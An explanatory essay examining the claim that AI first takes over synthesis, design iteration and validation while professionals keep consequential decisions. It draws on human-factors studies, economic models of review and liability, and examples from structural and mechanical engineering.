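# Augmentation and automation in professional work: does AI take over synthesis and checking first while people keep the consequential decisions?

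## What the claim says and where it comes from

When skilled work is augmented by artificial intelligence, a person still does part of the task and directs or judges the result. When it is automated, the system completes the task without a person doing any substantive part of it. A common forecast about the professions, called the sequence claim here, is that AI will first take over gathering information, trying out designs and checking results, while qualified people such as engineers and doctors keep responsibility for decisions where errors have serious consequences.

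A structural engineer choosing a steel beam for an office floor first collects the span, the weight of the floor, the load that the building code prescribes for offices, and the sections that suppliers stock. Then she tries a section and calculates how it behaves. For a beam that rests on a support at each end and carries an even load, the greatest bending moment (the turning effect the steel must resist) is wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the span. The sag at the middle grows with L⁴. If the span doubles and the load per metre stays the same, the same beam must resist four times the moment and sags sixteen times as far. A section can therefore be strong enough but still sag too much, so she tries a deeper one, or moves a column, and recalculates. Once she has a candidate, she checks it against the code and then approves it, and a contractor orders the steel.

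| Step | In the beam example | Who does it, on the sequence claim |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis: finding, combining and summarising the information that a decision needs | Span, loads, code clauses, available sections | AI |
| Design iteration: producing and testing successive versions of a design | Trying sections and column positions | AI |
| Validation: checking that a result is correct or fit for its purpose before anyone relies on it | Strength, sag, compliance with the code | AI |
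| Consequential decision: a choice whose error is costly or hard to reverse | Accepting the beam for construction | The engineer |

Real work doesn't divide this neatly. If the tenant plans to fill one room with filing cabinets, the standard office load is too low, and somebody has to think to ask. A system that assembles the inputs therefore determines much of the outcome, and an engineer who approves a correct calculation based on the wrong load has approved a bad beam. The last row also hides a distinction between choosing the beam and signing it off. Sign-off is the formal approval by which a person accepts responsibility for work, whoever or whatever did it. The signature on the drawing is the same whether the engineer chose the beam herself or barely looked at one that software chose.

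It also matters whether one is talking about a task or a job. Engineers rarely redo by hand the arithmetic that their software performs, so that task is automated. The job around it is augmented, since the engineer still decides what to calculate and what to do about the answer. A firm can truthfully call its engineers augmented while it automates most of what they used to do all day, including the tasks on which its juniors learned the trade. (Studies of chatbot use often draw the line elsewhere, by whether the user works through a problem with the system or simply hands it over.)

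### Four stages, and a line between the second and third

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had a vocabulary for this division of work long before language models, much of it developed for cockpits and control rooms. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. In a hospital, software might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis and recommend a treatment, and an automatic pump might then deliver the drug.

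Designers can set the degree of automation separately at each stage. For example, a machine can make a diagnosis fully automatically, and the physician alone can then choose the treatment. At the lowest settings for the decision stage, the machine gives the person a list of options. At higher settings, it picks one and acts unless the person vetoes it, and at the highest it acts without human input.

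Parasuraman and colleagues say that designers can automate the first two stages heavily if the system is reliable, but should automate the decision heavily only where mistakes do little harm. Where mistakes could do serious harm, the machine may suggest a preferred option, but a person should choose. This is very nearly the sequence claim, stated as a rule for designers rather than a prediction. Whether companies follow the rule, and whether it pays them to, are separate questions.

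The four stages fit professional work less neatly in design iteration, which involves both analysis and decision. A program that tries four hundred beams and shows the engineer three has analysed the options, but it has also rejected 397 of them, which is a kind of selection. The software does more of the deciding as it tries more versions.

The rule depends on an empirical bet that people cope better with a machine's failures if they have kept making the decisions themselves. The evidence is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments. The pattern it found is nicknamed "the lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls further. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the finding in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is degree of automation).

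The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Because the experiments measured different things, such as the time people took to find a fault or the accuracy of their decisions, the analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, from −1 to +1, between the degree of automation and performance. While the automation worked, more automation was associated with better performance, with an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments. When it broke down completely and people had to take over by hand, more automation was associated with worse performance, with a correlation of −0.34 across nine experiments. The analysts then looked separately at six experiments in which the increase in automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In those six, the correlation was +0.68 while the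 automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down.

That last number is fragile because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the analysts looked for the boundary after they had the main results. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. The general trade-off is better supported than the exact point where it becomes steep. The meta-analysis also doesn't identify a safe middle level of automation, since each step up seems to add some risk when the system fails.

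A separate experiment, reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), divided the work almost exactly as the sequence claim describes. A computer located and identified a target, while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots working this way responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation, and both automated conditions produced less tracking error than manual control. The paper recommends that pilots keep the final release for reasons of measured performance as well as ethics.

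The evidence is less clear for experts doing realistic work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested trained operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test the effect. In an exchange with another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning also questioned whether models based on stages of human information processing describe what operators do in complex systems at all. The dispute is unresolved, and it bears directly on the professions because their members are experts rather than students in a laboratory.

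These results also may not carry over to language models, because the experiments mostly studied automation that fails by stopping. A language model that fails at drafting a legal memo seldom stops; it returns a fluent memo with a wrong case in it, and the lawyer has to notice the error.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Sometimes a person acts on wrong advice, as when the engineer accepts an undersized beam because the program proposed it. A person may also fail to act because the machine gave no warning, as when the checking software does not flag an overloaded column and the engineer never looks at it. After a system has been right for months, its user has reason to stop checking, and so pays the least attention when the first serious error occurs. The division of work in the sequence claim makes this worse in one respect, because AI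 also does the validation. The engineer would keep the decision, but she would base it on a check she did not perform.

### Sixty years of the same division of labour

The idea that machines prepare and people decide is about as old as interactive computing. In the spring and summer of 1957, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tried to keep a record of what he did during working hours. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) reported that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he had to compare six experimental measurements of how background noise affects the intelligibility of speech, but no two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way. He spent several hours on calculations to make the figures comparable, then saw the answer in a few seconds.

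He studied only himself and admitted that the sample was inadequate, but the division of work he proposed resembles the current claim. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, evaluate the results and handle the very unlikely situations for which the computer had no routine. Between decisions, computers would search, calculate, plot, simulate and test models against data.

Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary, though fairly long. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of what people then considered exclusively human. A study group on Air Force research had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, which by his reckoning left about 15 years to use the partnership. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he added. He also described systems that "started out to be fully automatic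 but fell short of the goal", in which human operators do whatever proved infeasible to automate. The two arrangements can look the same, with a machine doing most of the work and a person making the final call, but the person's role is less secure if they are there only because the engineers have not finished automating it.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set out a programme for "augmenting" people, by which he meant increasing their capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He included attorneys, designers and diplomats. His illustration is an architect designing a building on a steep hillside, working at a screen with a computer called the "clerk". The clerk redraws the excavation each time the architect revises it, fetches handbook data when he asks, and works out that one window will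 reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The example covers synthesis, design iteration and validation, with every choice about the building left to the architect. Engelbart offered it as fiction, to show a direction, and did not consider what would happen if the clerk also proposed the building.

Once machine learning had spread through large companies, MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Machines Can't Do (Yet) in Real Work Settings* drew on 30 cases and found far more augmentation than full automation. It reported that AI was good at making a first attempt at a decision, but that a person often had to make the final judgment when the decision was consequential. At the bank Morgan Stanley, for instance, software picked out investment ideas for each client, and the financial adviser chose which to send.

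Many of the reasons given in the article, though, were limits of the software of the day. One system could not tell whether an applicant for life insurance took an anti-nausea drug for chemotherapy or for morning sickness. Another could not judge the tone of a piece of writing. Current language models handle tone routinely, and the article acknowledged that a reader in 2032 might find it quaintly mistaken. If a person keeps a decision because the machine cannot yet make it, that reason disappears once the machine can, but better software does not remove the need for someone to answer for the result.

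### The case for collaboration, and the case against it

A recent version of the idea appears in *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) by Autor, an economist at MIT, and Manyika, a senior executive at Google. They distinguish automation tools from collaboration tools. Automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic transmissions, work without oversight and make the user's expertise unnecessary. Collaboration tools, such as chain saws and stethoscopes, multiply the user's expertise and are of little use without it. AI can be built as either, but they think it can't be both at once for the same task.

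They argue that an automation tool has to be close to flawless, just as an automatic transmission that sometimes failed to shift would be intolerable. A tool that assists an expert can meet a lower standard. A stethoscope, for example, only has to leave the doctor better informed than she was without it. If a human expert must stand by to prevent a catastrophe, the automation has not done what it was meant to do. It has probably also made the expert less able to step in, because attention wanders and skills decay when a machine does the work.

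Autor and Manyika use Air France Flight 447 as their example. In June 2009 the aircraft's airspeed sensors iced over, a fairly routine and temporary fault. The autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended, and handed control to a startled crew amid many warnings. The crew, who had little recent practice at flying by hand, put a sound aircraft into a stall and did not recover it. Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, a transparent screen that shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight. The display does not fly the aircraft, so if it fails during a landing, the pilot's hands are already on the controls. They write that airlines have found that landings with the display lead to fewer tail strikes and tyre blowouts than automatic landings do, but they give no figures.

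Autor and Manyika want people to keep making what they call expert decisions, which are high-stakes, one-off choices with no clear right answer, where the quality of the choice still matters. This category is narrower than consequential decisions. Deciding how to treat a patient with advanced cancer belongs to both. Approving a floor beam is consequential because a collapse would kill people, but there is a right answer to whether the beam meets the code. By Autor and Manyika's reasoning, approving the beam should be easier to automate than deciding on the treatment, and if engineers keep that approval, it will be for some reason other than the subtlety of the judgment.

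The stethoscope comparison also makes some AI systems seem more collaborative than they are, since a stethoscope does not propose a diagnosis. A system that returns a finished answer for approval leaves the expert to accept or reject it, and adding that approval step does not make the system a collaboration tool like a head-up display. Autor and Manyika warn that a machine that tries and fails to automate a task makes a bad collaborator. They also concede that AI is the first machine that can make high-stakes, one-off expert decisions at scale, and that it may in time do better at some diagnostic tasks on its own. In August 2025 they judged that AI would not be ready to replace experts outright for most of the next decade, but that was a judgment about capability, which has advanced quickly since.

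Others expect people to keep the consequential decisions only briefly. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted "human-level performance on most, if not all professional tasks", with most work done at a computer fully automated within 12 to 18 months. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) reported the forecast in February 2026, so its deadline falls between February and August 2027. The article contrasted it with a 2025 Thomson Reuters report, which found lawyers, accountants and auditors using AI for targeted tasks such as document review. That finding concerned an earlier generation of tools, and it is also what the first stage of the sequence claim would look like. Only the "if not all" part of Suleyman's forecast contradicts the sequence claim, because if Licklider's 85 per cent is anywhere near typical, software could automate most professional tasks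 and still leave every consequential decision with a person.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, make a more thorough opposing argument in *The future of AI is already written*. Their company works on automating whole jobs, so it has a stake in the answer, as Google does because it sells assistants. They agree that AI will augment workers in the short run, because its abilities are limited. They argue that systems that replace workers will win in the long run, but give no date. In their example, a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to clean each room, whereas a thousand robots that work alone can clean a thousand rooms. They expect competition to remove any step that still requires a person, because that step is a bottleneck.

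The cleaning example is convenient because a badly cleaned room is easy to put right. When the choice is of a beam or a drug, the saving from removing the engineer or doctor has to be weighed against the errors that person would have caught, and the result depends on what checking costs. But this reply works only if the person does catch errors. If the software chooses better alone than with the person, then the person slows the work and adds mistakes, and Barnett and colleagues have the stronger argument.

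So Licklider, Autor and Manyika, and the founders of Mechanize disagree less about which work AI takes over first than about how long people will keep the rest. All of them would expect AI to take over document review while lawyers kept giving the advice. A profession in which AI does the preparation and people make the decisions is therefore weak evidence, on its own, for any one of their views.

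### What to ask of each case

The sequence claim is that AI took on synthesis, design iteration and validation before it took on decisions. Testing it means establishing what the software did and when. A field in which software approved and refused applications long before it could read the file would count against the claim, even if AI now writes many summaries there.

It is harder to establish whether the person who keeps the decision affects the outcome, and their signature is not enough to show it. A reviewer who never changes anything may have excellent software or may have stopped reading, and we cannot distinguish the two from the rate of changes alone. Better evidence is how often the person catches the software's known errors, and how often the same person overrules it when it was right. Someone who often overrules correct software has real influence but makes the results worse.

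A further question is whether this arrangement lasts and whether it beats AI working alone. Most trials compare professionals who have the tool with professionals who do not. These trials can show that AI helps professionals, but testing whether professionals improve on AI alone requires a third arm in which the system works by itself on the same cases. Even then, the result holds only for the model tested. Where AI alone does as well or better, the reason for keeping a person involved must be something other than accuracy, such as a law, a licensing requirement, an insurer's terms or a patient's wish to hear the news from a doctor.

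## When it pays to keep a person in charge of the decision

A reviewer costs money on every case but saves money only when she corrects a mistake the software made. The one-line calculation shown here compares the cost with the savings, using made-up figures for illustration.

Let a be the AI's error rate when it works alone, h the error rate that remains after a person has reviewed its output, L the loss from one error, and c the cost of one review. Without a reviewer, the average loss per case is a × L. With one, it is h × L plus the cost of the review. Review therefore pays when

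(a − h) × L > c

Suppose a review costs $50 and cuts the AI's error rate from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. If an error costs $1,000, the review prevents an average loss of $30 per case, which is less than the reviewer's fee. If an error costs $1 million, it prevents an average loss of $30,000. The review pays for itself when an error costs more than about $1,667, so at these error rates almost any serious decision justifies a reviewer. This is the intuition behind the claim that AI takes over synthesis and checking first while people keep the consequential decisions.

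If the software improves until it errs in 0.1 per cent of cases, and review cuts that to 0.09 per cent, the reviewer saves an average of $100 on a million-dollar decision. That is still more than the $50 she costs, but review now breaks even at $500,000 instead of $1,667.

If h is higher than a, review does harm, and higher stakes make the harm larger. Review can become harmful as the software improves, even if the reviewer gets no worse at her job. Suppose she catches 60 per cent of the software's errors and wrongly overrules one correct answer in a thousand. If the software has a 5 per cent error rate, it makes 50,000 mistakes in a million cases, and she fixes 30,000 of them and adds about 950 of her own. If the error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, the software makes 1,000 mistakes, and she fixes 600 and adds 999.

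| AI alone (a) | After review (h) | Loss per error (L) | Loss avoided per case | Is a $50 review worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | $1,000 | $30 | No |
| 5% | 2% | $1 million | $30,000 | Yes |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | $1 million | $100 | Yes, by $50 |
| 0.1% | 0.14% | $1 million | −$400 | No, it does harm |

Accuracy is a reason to keep a person in charge of a high-stakes decision only if that person catches more errors than they introduce. Experiments, several of them on doctors, have tested whether professionals do.

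The rule is crude because it treats all errors as equally costly and assumes that the firm knows a. A reviewer who misses small slips but catches the error that would bring down a building is worth far more than her value of h suggests. As for a, *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI spreads slowly in high-stakes uses because its failures are hard to foresee in testing. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but did much worse in hospitals. A firm that doesn't yet know its software's error rate can learn it from the reviews, which is a reason to pay for them that the formula leaves out.

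### Deciding how bad an error is

The rule also takes L as given, but somebody has to decide how bad a wrong answer would be. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) treat AI as a cheaper way of making predictions, meaning estimates of facts the decision-maker doesn't know. They use "judgment" to mean working out the payoffs, or what each possible result of an action would be worth.

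Suppose software estimates a 4 per cent chance that a lump is cancer. Whether to take a biopsy depends on how much worse the patient considers a missed cancer than an unnecessary biopsy. If she thinks it is 50 times as bad, the expected harm of waiting is 4 per cent of 50, or 2, against 1 for the biopsy, so she should have the biopsy. If another patient thinks it is only ten times as bad, the expected harm of waiting is 0.4, so she should wait. The same prediction leads to opposite decisions because the patients have different preferences, which a better scan could not detect.

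Prediction and judgment are complements in this theory, so better prediction makes judgment more valuable, as long as judgment is not too difficult. But Agrawal and colleagues find that in a complex setting, with very many possible situations, the effect depends a great deal on whether better prediction makes it possible to automate the decision itself. If people can work out the payoffs in advance and write them down, software can apply them. A building code records this kind of judgment. A committee weighed the price of steel against the risk of collapse years ago, and the engineer who approves a floor beam mostly applies the committee's judgment rather than her own. The remaining cases, where nobody has written the payoffs down or could, roughly match Autor and Manyika's category of one-off decisions without a clear right answer.

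Even when it pays to keep a person in charge, that person may hand the decision to a machine. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) shows that better prediction raises the value of some kinds of judgment and lowers the value of others. It also shows that people with limited attention will leave some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved them. For example, a doctor with sixty results to review before lunch may accept the default on all of them, including two where the patient's wishes should have changed the answer.

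### What it costs to check

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's), Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) doubt that judgment will stay scarce, because they expect that AI agents able to plan and learn will take over much of it. They think the lasting bottleneck is verification, a person's ability to check, at an acceptable cost, whether the machine did the right thing.

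In one model, the cost of verifying a task is w × t / S, where w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the outcome is known, and S is her stock of experience. A compiler rejects faulty code in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to go wrong. The delay adds to the cost even if the inspection is short, because whoever approved the work is answerable for it all that time. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee a result that a novice would have to wait for, but experts also earn more. If an expert has twice her junior's experience and earns 2.8 times the wage, verification costs about 40 per cent more with her, even though she is twice as quick.

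A firm checks a task only if this cost is below its budget for the task, which should be (a − h) × L in the terms of the review rule. When checking is too expensive, the software is cheap, and the firm would not pay for most of the damage, Catalini and colleagues expect the firm to deploy the software unchecked rather than leave the task to people. They call this region the "Runaway Risk Zone".

Catalini and colleagues disagree with one part of the sequence claim, which gives validation to AI along with synthesis and design iteration. They recommend a "sandwich", in which people set the aim, machines do the work, and people verify the result and take responsibility for it. They argue that using AI to check AI looks cheap, but the checker tends to share the blind spots of the system it checks. Two checkers that each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their errors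 are independent, but if they miss the same errors, the second raises confidence without catching anything more. This objection is much weaker where a check is exact, as with a formal proof about a piece of software, and they accept that it is safe to use answers that are much easier to check than to produce.

They also think the human checker's position will weaken over time. People gain experience by doing routine work, so automating that work leaves fewer people able to check the rest, an effect they call the "Missing Junior Loop". Meanwhile, every correction a senior expert makes can become training data for the system she corrects. All of this is theoretical, and they assume a large penalty for errors that AI checkers share. The actual size of that penalty will differ between a model reviewing its own memo and a separately built program recalculating a beam.

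The effort of checking AI's work also affects how much of a job firms hand over at once. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps. In its example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI can do the middle three steps as a chain, passing its output from one to the next, and the data scientist checks only the draft report. The paper calls the report augmented and the fetching and analysis automated, because nobody checks those two steps.

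When AI carries out a chain of steps and a person checks only the final result, adding another AI step requires no extra review. Giving that step to a person breaks the chain and creates another point at which someone has to check. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person would do better. However, longer chains are less reliable. If the AI gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, a single step fails in 2 cases out of 100 and a chain of three fails in about 6. The person checking at the end also has to work out from the finished report whether the data were wrong at the start.

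Demirer and colleagues tested the idea by combining ratings of how suitable AI is for the tasks in each occupation with Anthropic's data on which tasks AI actually performs. The steps AI performed tended to be next to each other in the workflow, and AI was more likely to perform a given step in occupations where it also performed the neighbouring ones. A language model supplied the order of the steps, so the result depends on how well that order matches the way people work. If the pattern is real, it helps explain why AI might take over synthesis, design iteration and validation together, leaving the final decision to a person who might know rather little about what she is approving.

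### What happens to the rest of the job

When AI takes over the preparation for a decision, the person in charge has more time to make it. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so doing one task badly spoils the whole job. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, she spends that time on the others.

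Suppose a lawyer has ten hours for document review and strategy. The quality of each task is the number of hours she gives it divided by ten, and the overall result is the product of the two. If she spends five hours on each, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If software takes over document review at a quality of 0.5, no better than hers, she can spend all ten hours on strategy, and the result doubles to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Even software with a quality of 0.3 would improve the result. Automating document review also raises the standard a machine must meet on strategy, because she now does that task at a quality of 1. If the firm then gave strategy to a machine with her earlier quality of 0.5, the result would fall back to 0.25.

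The best economic argument that people will keep the consequential decisions in the long run is that those decisions become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them. Labour income can also rise under partial automation. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), a plain account of the theory, gives the example of a radiologist who is freed from routine triage and spends more time putting the evidence together into a diagnosis.

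But the lawyer has to spend the extra hours on the decision. A firm could instead give her twice as many clients, or employ half as many lawyers. The decision is also now the only task she is paid for, so a machine that could do it tolerably would save the firm her whole salary. Gans concedes that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible. He adds that automating one task changes the return to automating the next, so firms may buy a package of tools "rather than move through a tidy sequence". In that case there may be no long period in which AI prepares and people decide.

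The gains may not reach everyone in the profession either. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), redrawing the boundaries between jobs can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. For example, a partner might keep the decision while the associate's job disappears. Catalini's missing juniors would come about in the same way.

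In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2026) consider workers who delegate a task only when the tool is better at it than they are. For example, suppose output is the square root of the product of a worker's skills at two tasks. A weaker worker with skills of 1 and 2.25 produces 1.5, and a stronger one with skills of 4 and 9 produces 6. If both get a tool with a capability of 4 on the first task, the weaker worker produces 3 and the stronger gains nothing, so the gap shrinks from 4.5 to 3. If the tool's capability rises to 16, both delegate the first task and produce 6 and 12. The gap widens to 6 because the workers now differ only in their skill at the second task, which is not automated.

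In this model, professionals hand over even consequential decisions once the tool is better at them than they are, so the weaker ones do so first and the best last. The tool never makes anyone's work worse, because the model assumes that everyone knows exactly how good it is. Benzell and Myers admit that this assumption is "not innocuous" and point to experiments in which people with access to AI did worse than people without it, presumably because they misjudged the tool. If professionals delegate too much or too little, the error rate after review can be higher than it would have been for either the person or the software alone.

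A person may also keep the decision but no longer need to be an expert. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) distinguish three effects of AI on a task. Augmentation makes people more productive at it, automation replaces their labour with capital, and simplification lowers the skill it requires. For example, software augments an engineer's work if it lets her check ten beams in the time one used to take. It automates the work if it checks the beams unaided, and simplifies the work if it lets a technician check them.

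Althoff and Reichardt fitted their model to the careers of Americans in a long-running survey, then used language models to assess what AI could do to each task. In their scenario of moderate AI progress, the ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile wages falls by 24 per cent, mostly because of simplification, and average wages rise by 28 per cent. Once they include the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for less skilled workers, the ratio falls by 15 per cent and average wages rise by only 0.3 per cent. Because the average gain is so sensitive to assumptions, the distinction is more useful here than the forecast. A hospital that replaces a consultant with a nurse and a good program keeps a person in the decision and lowers the cost of review, but it gains only if the nurse catches the program's mistakes about as often as the consultant did.

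### Tasks that nobody can mark automatically

AI's error rate varies by task and may depend less on the stakes than on whether anyone can check the answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between what AI achieves on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In the first results from their tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers by leading agents.

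METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found a similar gap in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but remained weaker where the work called for judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely cause is that developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well where a computer can mark the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics, but badly where success is ill-defined or takes years to show.

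These tests covered research, and no doctors or engineers took part. Still, they suggest a different order of automation from the sequence claim, which ranks work by how serious an error would be. If AI gets good first at work that is easy to check, it could be ready to approve floor beams before it can choose a good conference theme.

Where success takes years to show, the AI is likely to err more often, which strengthens the case for human review. But by Catalini's formula, checking is also hardest there, and the reviewer gets little feedback on whether her corrections were right. Kapoor and colleagues expect organisations to change more slowly than AI capabilities, but they criticise people who treat today's professions as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

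### Someone to pay, someone to punish

Liability is a separate reason to keep a person in charge, and it would apply even if the software never needed an expert to correct it. When a floor collapses, the victims need someone who can compensate them, and the public may want someone a court can punish. Software owns nothing and cannot go to prison. Catalini and colleagues predict that in fields such as medical diagnosis and structural engineering, AI will produce the answer and willingness to take on liability will be scarce.

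Liability also affects whether a firm will pay for review, because the firm counts only the part of L that it expects to pay. If an error causes a million-dollar loss and a $50 review cuts the error rate from 5 to 2 per cent, the review is worth buying even for a firm that would bear only 0.2 per cent of the loss. The firm would have to bear more than half of the loss if the review only cut the rate from 0.1 to 0.09 per cent. As software improves, liability therefore has to be stricter for a firm to keep the same reviewer.

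But a company or an insurer can pay for losses without any expert deciding the case. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect software firms to sell "indemnified outcomes", in which the customer buys a result and the seller covers the loss if it is wrong. An insurer covering software that errs in 0.1 per cent of million-dollar decisions would expect claims of $1,000 per decision. It would insist on a $50 human review that cut claims to $900, but reject one that raised the error rate to 0.14 per cent and claims to $1,400. Making someone liable for the whole loss ensures that they weigh the cost of a review against its effect on claims, but doesn't guarantee that they will keep an expert.

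Catalini and colleagues reply that no one can profitably insure work without a cheap way to verify it, so the best experts will move to the firms that carry the risk. That is plausible for new kinds of work with no record of claims. Once a record exists, an insurer can use it to set a price and have its experts inspect a sample of the work. Those experts would influence the software and the premium but would not be in charge of each decision.

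Insurance has its own limits. A company with $10 million cannot pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and if it fails, the victims bear the remaining losses. Insurers also depend on errors being spread out, as they are when a thousand engineers make different mistakes in different years. A single defect in a widely used program could undersize a thousand beams in the same week. Both problems call for larger reserves and for checks that do not depend on the same software, such as review by an independent engineer.

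An insurer can pay a damages claim against a professional, but it cannot serve a sentence or lose a medical licence for them. Fear of these punishments may make professionals more careful, but care helps only if they have the time, information and authority to change the outcome. Otherwise, the threat of punishment gives the public someone to blame without reducing errors, which is one reason engineering licence rules require more than a signature.

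## Design and simulation in mechanical, process and chip engineering

Engineers design in a loop. They write down the requirements, draw a shape that might meet them, simulate how it behaves, compare the results with the requirements, and revise. For a truck bracket, the team divides the drawing into thousands of small elements and runs software that calculates the stress in each one. If a corner is too weak, someone thickens it and the team runs the simulation again. Engineers spend much of this time preparing calculations and moving data between programs.

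Engineers use AI for design and simulation in three ways. Language models search standards and past designs, learned models replace slow simulations with quick estimates, and agents operate the design software.

AI has taken on checking more slowly than design. Engineers separate verification, which asks whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which asks whether it does what its users need. The sequence claim calls both validation and assigns them to AI. *Data-Driven Methods and AI in Engineering Design* (Afifi, Wittig and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 114 papers on mechanical products from 2014 to mid-2024. Learned models were common in research on designing, detailing and integrating products, but contributed little to validation, which relies on field tests and real users. The review covers published research rather than practice, and it ends before AI agents became useful.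 Still, it suggests that AI did not take on design iteration and validation together.

### Searching standards and drawings

A general language model's training data doesn't include a firm's own drawings, and the model may misstate a standard. Search tools address this by splitting these documents into passages, finding those closest in meaning to the engineer's question and adding them to the model's prompt. The engineer gets an answer with the relevant clause attached, which she can open and read.

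Drawings are harder. The master drawing of a chemical plant, the piping and instrumentation diagram, shows every pump, valve and instrument and the pipes between them. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (Schweidtmann and Demeyer, 2026) cites research software that stores such a diagram as a network of items and connections. An engineer can then ask in plain English which valves isolate a pump, and the software follows the pipes to find them.

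The answers depend on the quality of the records. In an older plant, engineers may first have to work out what exists from scanned drawings and outdated lists. A search can also return the right clause but miss the amendment that changes it. Engineers can easily catch a wrong quotation by opening the linked source, but an omission is harder to notice because no link leads to the missing text.

### Quick estimates of slow physics

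A detailed simulation of airflow or stress can take hours. Engineers therefore simulate a few hundred designs, fit a statistical model called a surrogate to the results, and use it to estimate the rest in seconds or less. The surrogate only relates the inputs of those simulations to their outputs, and contains no physics unless someone builds some in.

A program that predicts well within the range of its data can be badly wrong outside it, as a floor beam shows. Under the same load per metre, a beam's sag grows with the fourth power of its span, so a beam that sags 1 mm over 4 metres will sag about 5 mm over 6 metres and 16 mm over 8 metres. A program that fits a parabola through those three results predicts 9.7 mm at 7 metres, close to the true figure of 9.4 mm. At 12 metres it predicts 58.5 mm, but the beam will actually sag 81 mm. If the limit is one two-hundredth of the span, or 60 mm,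 the program would approve a beam that sags too much, and nothing in its output would mark this prediction as less reliable than the one for 7 metres.

Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, make the general point that most current AI models "perform poorly outside their intended scope". Some surrogates do give a warning. One common type, the Gaussian process, assumes that similar designs behave similarly, and measures the similarity of two designs as

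exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between them (in wall thickness, for example) and ℓ is a length that the fitting process sets. Designs one ℓ apart have a similarity of 0.61, and at three ℓ it is 0.01. Far from all its data, the model falls back towards the average of the designs it has seen and reports a wide margin of error.

That warning covers only the variables in the model. If every beam in the training set carried a standard office load, load is not an input. An engineer who asks about a room full of filing cabinets will get a confident answer for an ordinary office, because the training set includes similar spans.

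A surrogate's errors cause more trouble when a program uses it to search for the best design. Some predictions are too high and others too low, so a program that looks for the lowest predicted stress will tend to pick a design whose stress the surrogate has underestimated. The remedy takes only one more run of the slow simulation, on the chosen design.

### A drone wing with no engineer in the loop

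An agent can run the whole loop by writing the input files for each program, starting it, reading the results and deciding what to try next. In *Engineering.ai*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a team of such agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A "Chief Engineer" agent plans the project and assigns tasks to four others, which handle aerodynamics, noise, structure and optimisation. The agents use established open-source software for the calculations. Xu and colleagues describe the system as near-autonomous, including in its engineering decisions.

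They demonstrated it on one aluminium wing for a small drone, 10 centimetres from front to back and 20 centimetres long. The agents simulated airflow in 12 cases covering four standard wing profiles, chose the profile with the best ratio of lift to drag, and then calculated stresses for 432 versions of the internal structure. All this took two to three hours. The paper reports a 100 per cent success rate, which means that all 432 calculations ran to completion without human help, not that their results were correct.

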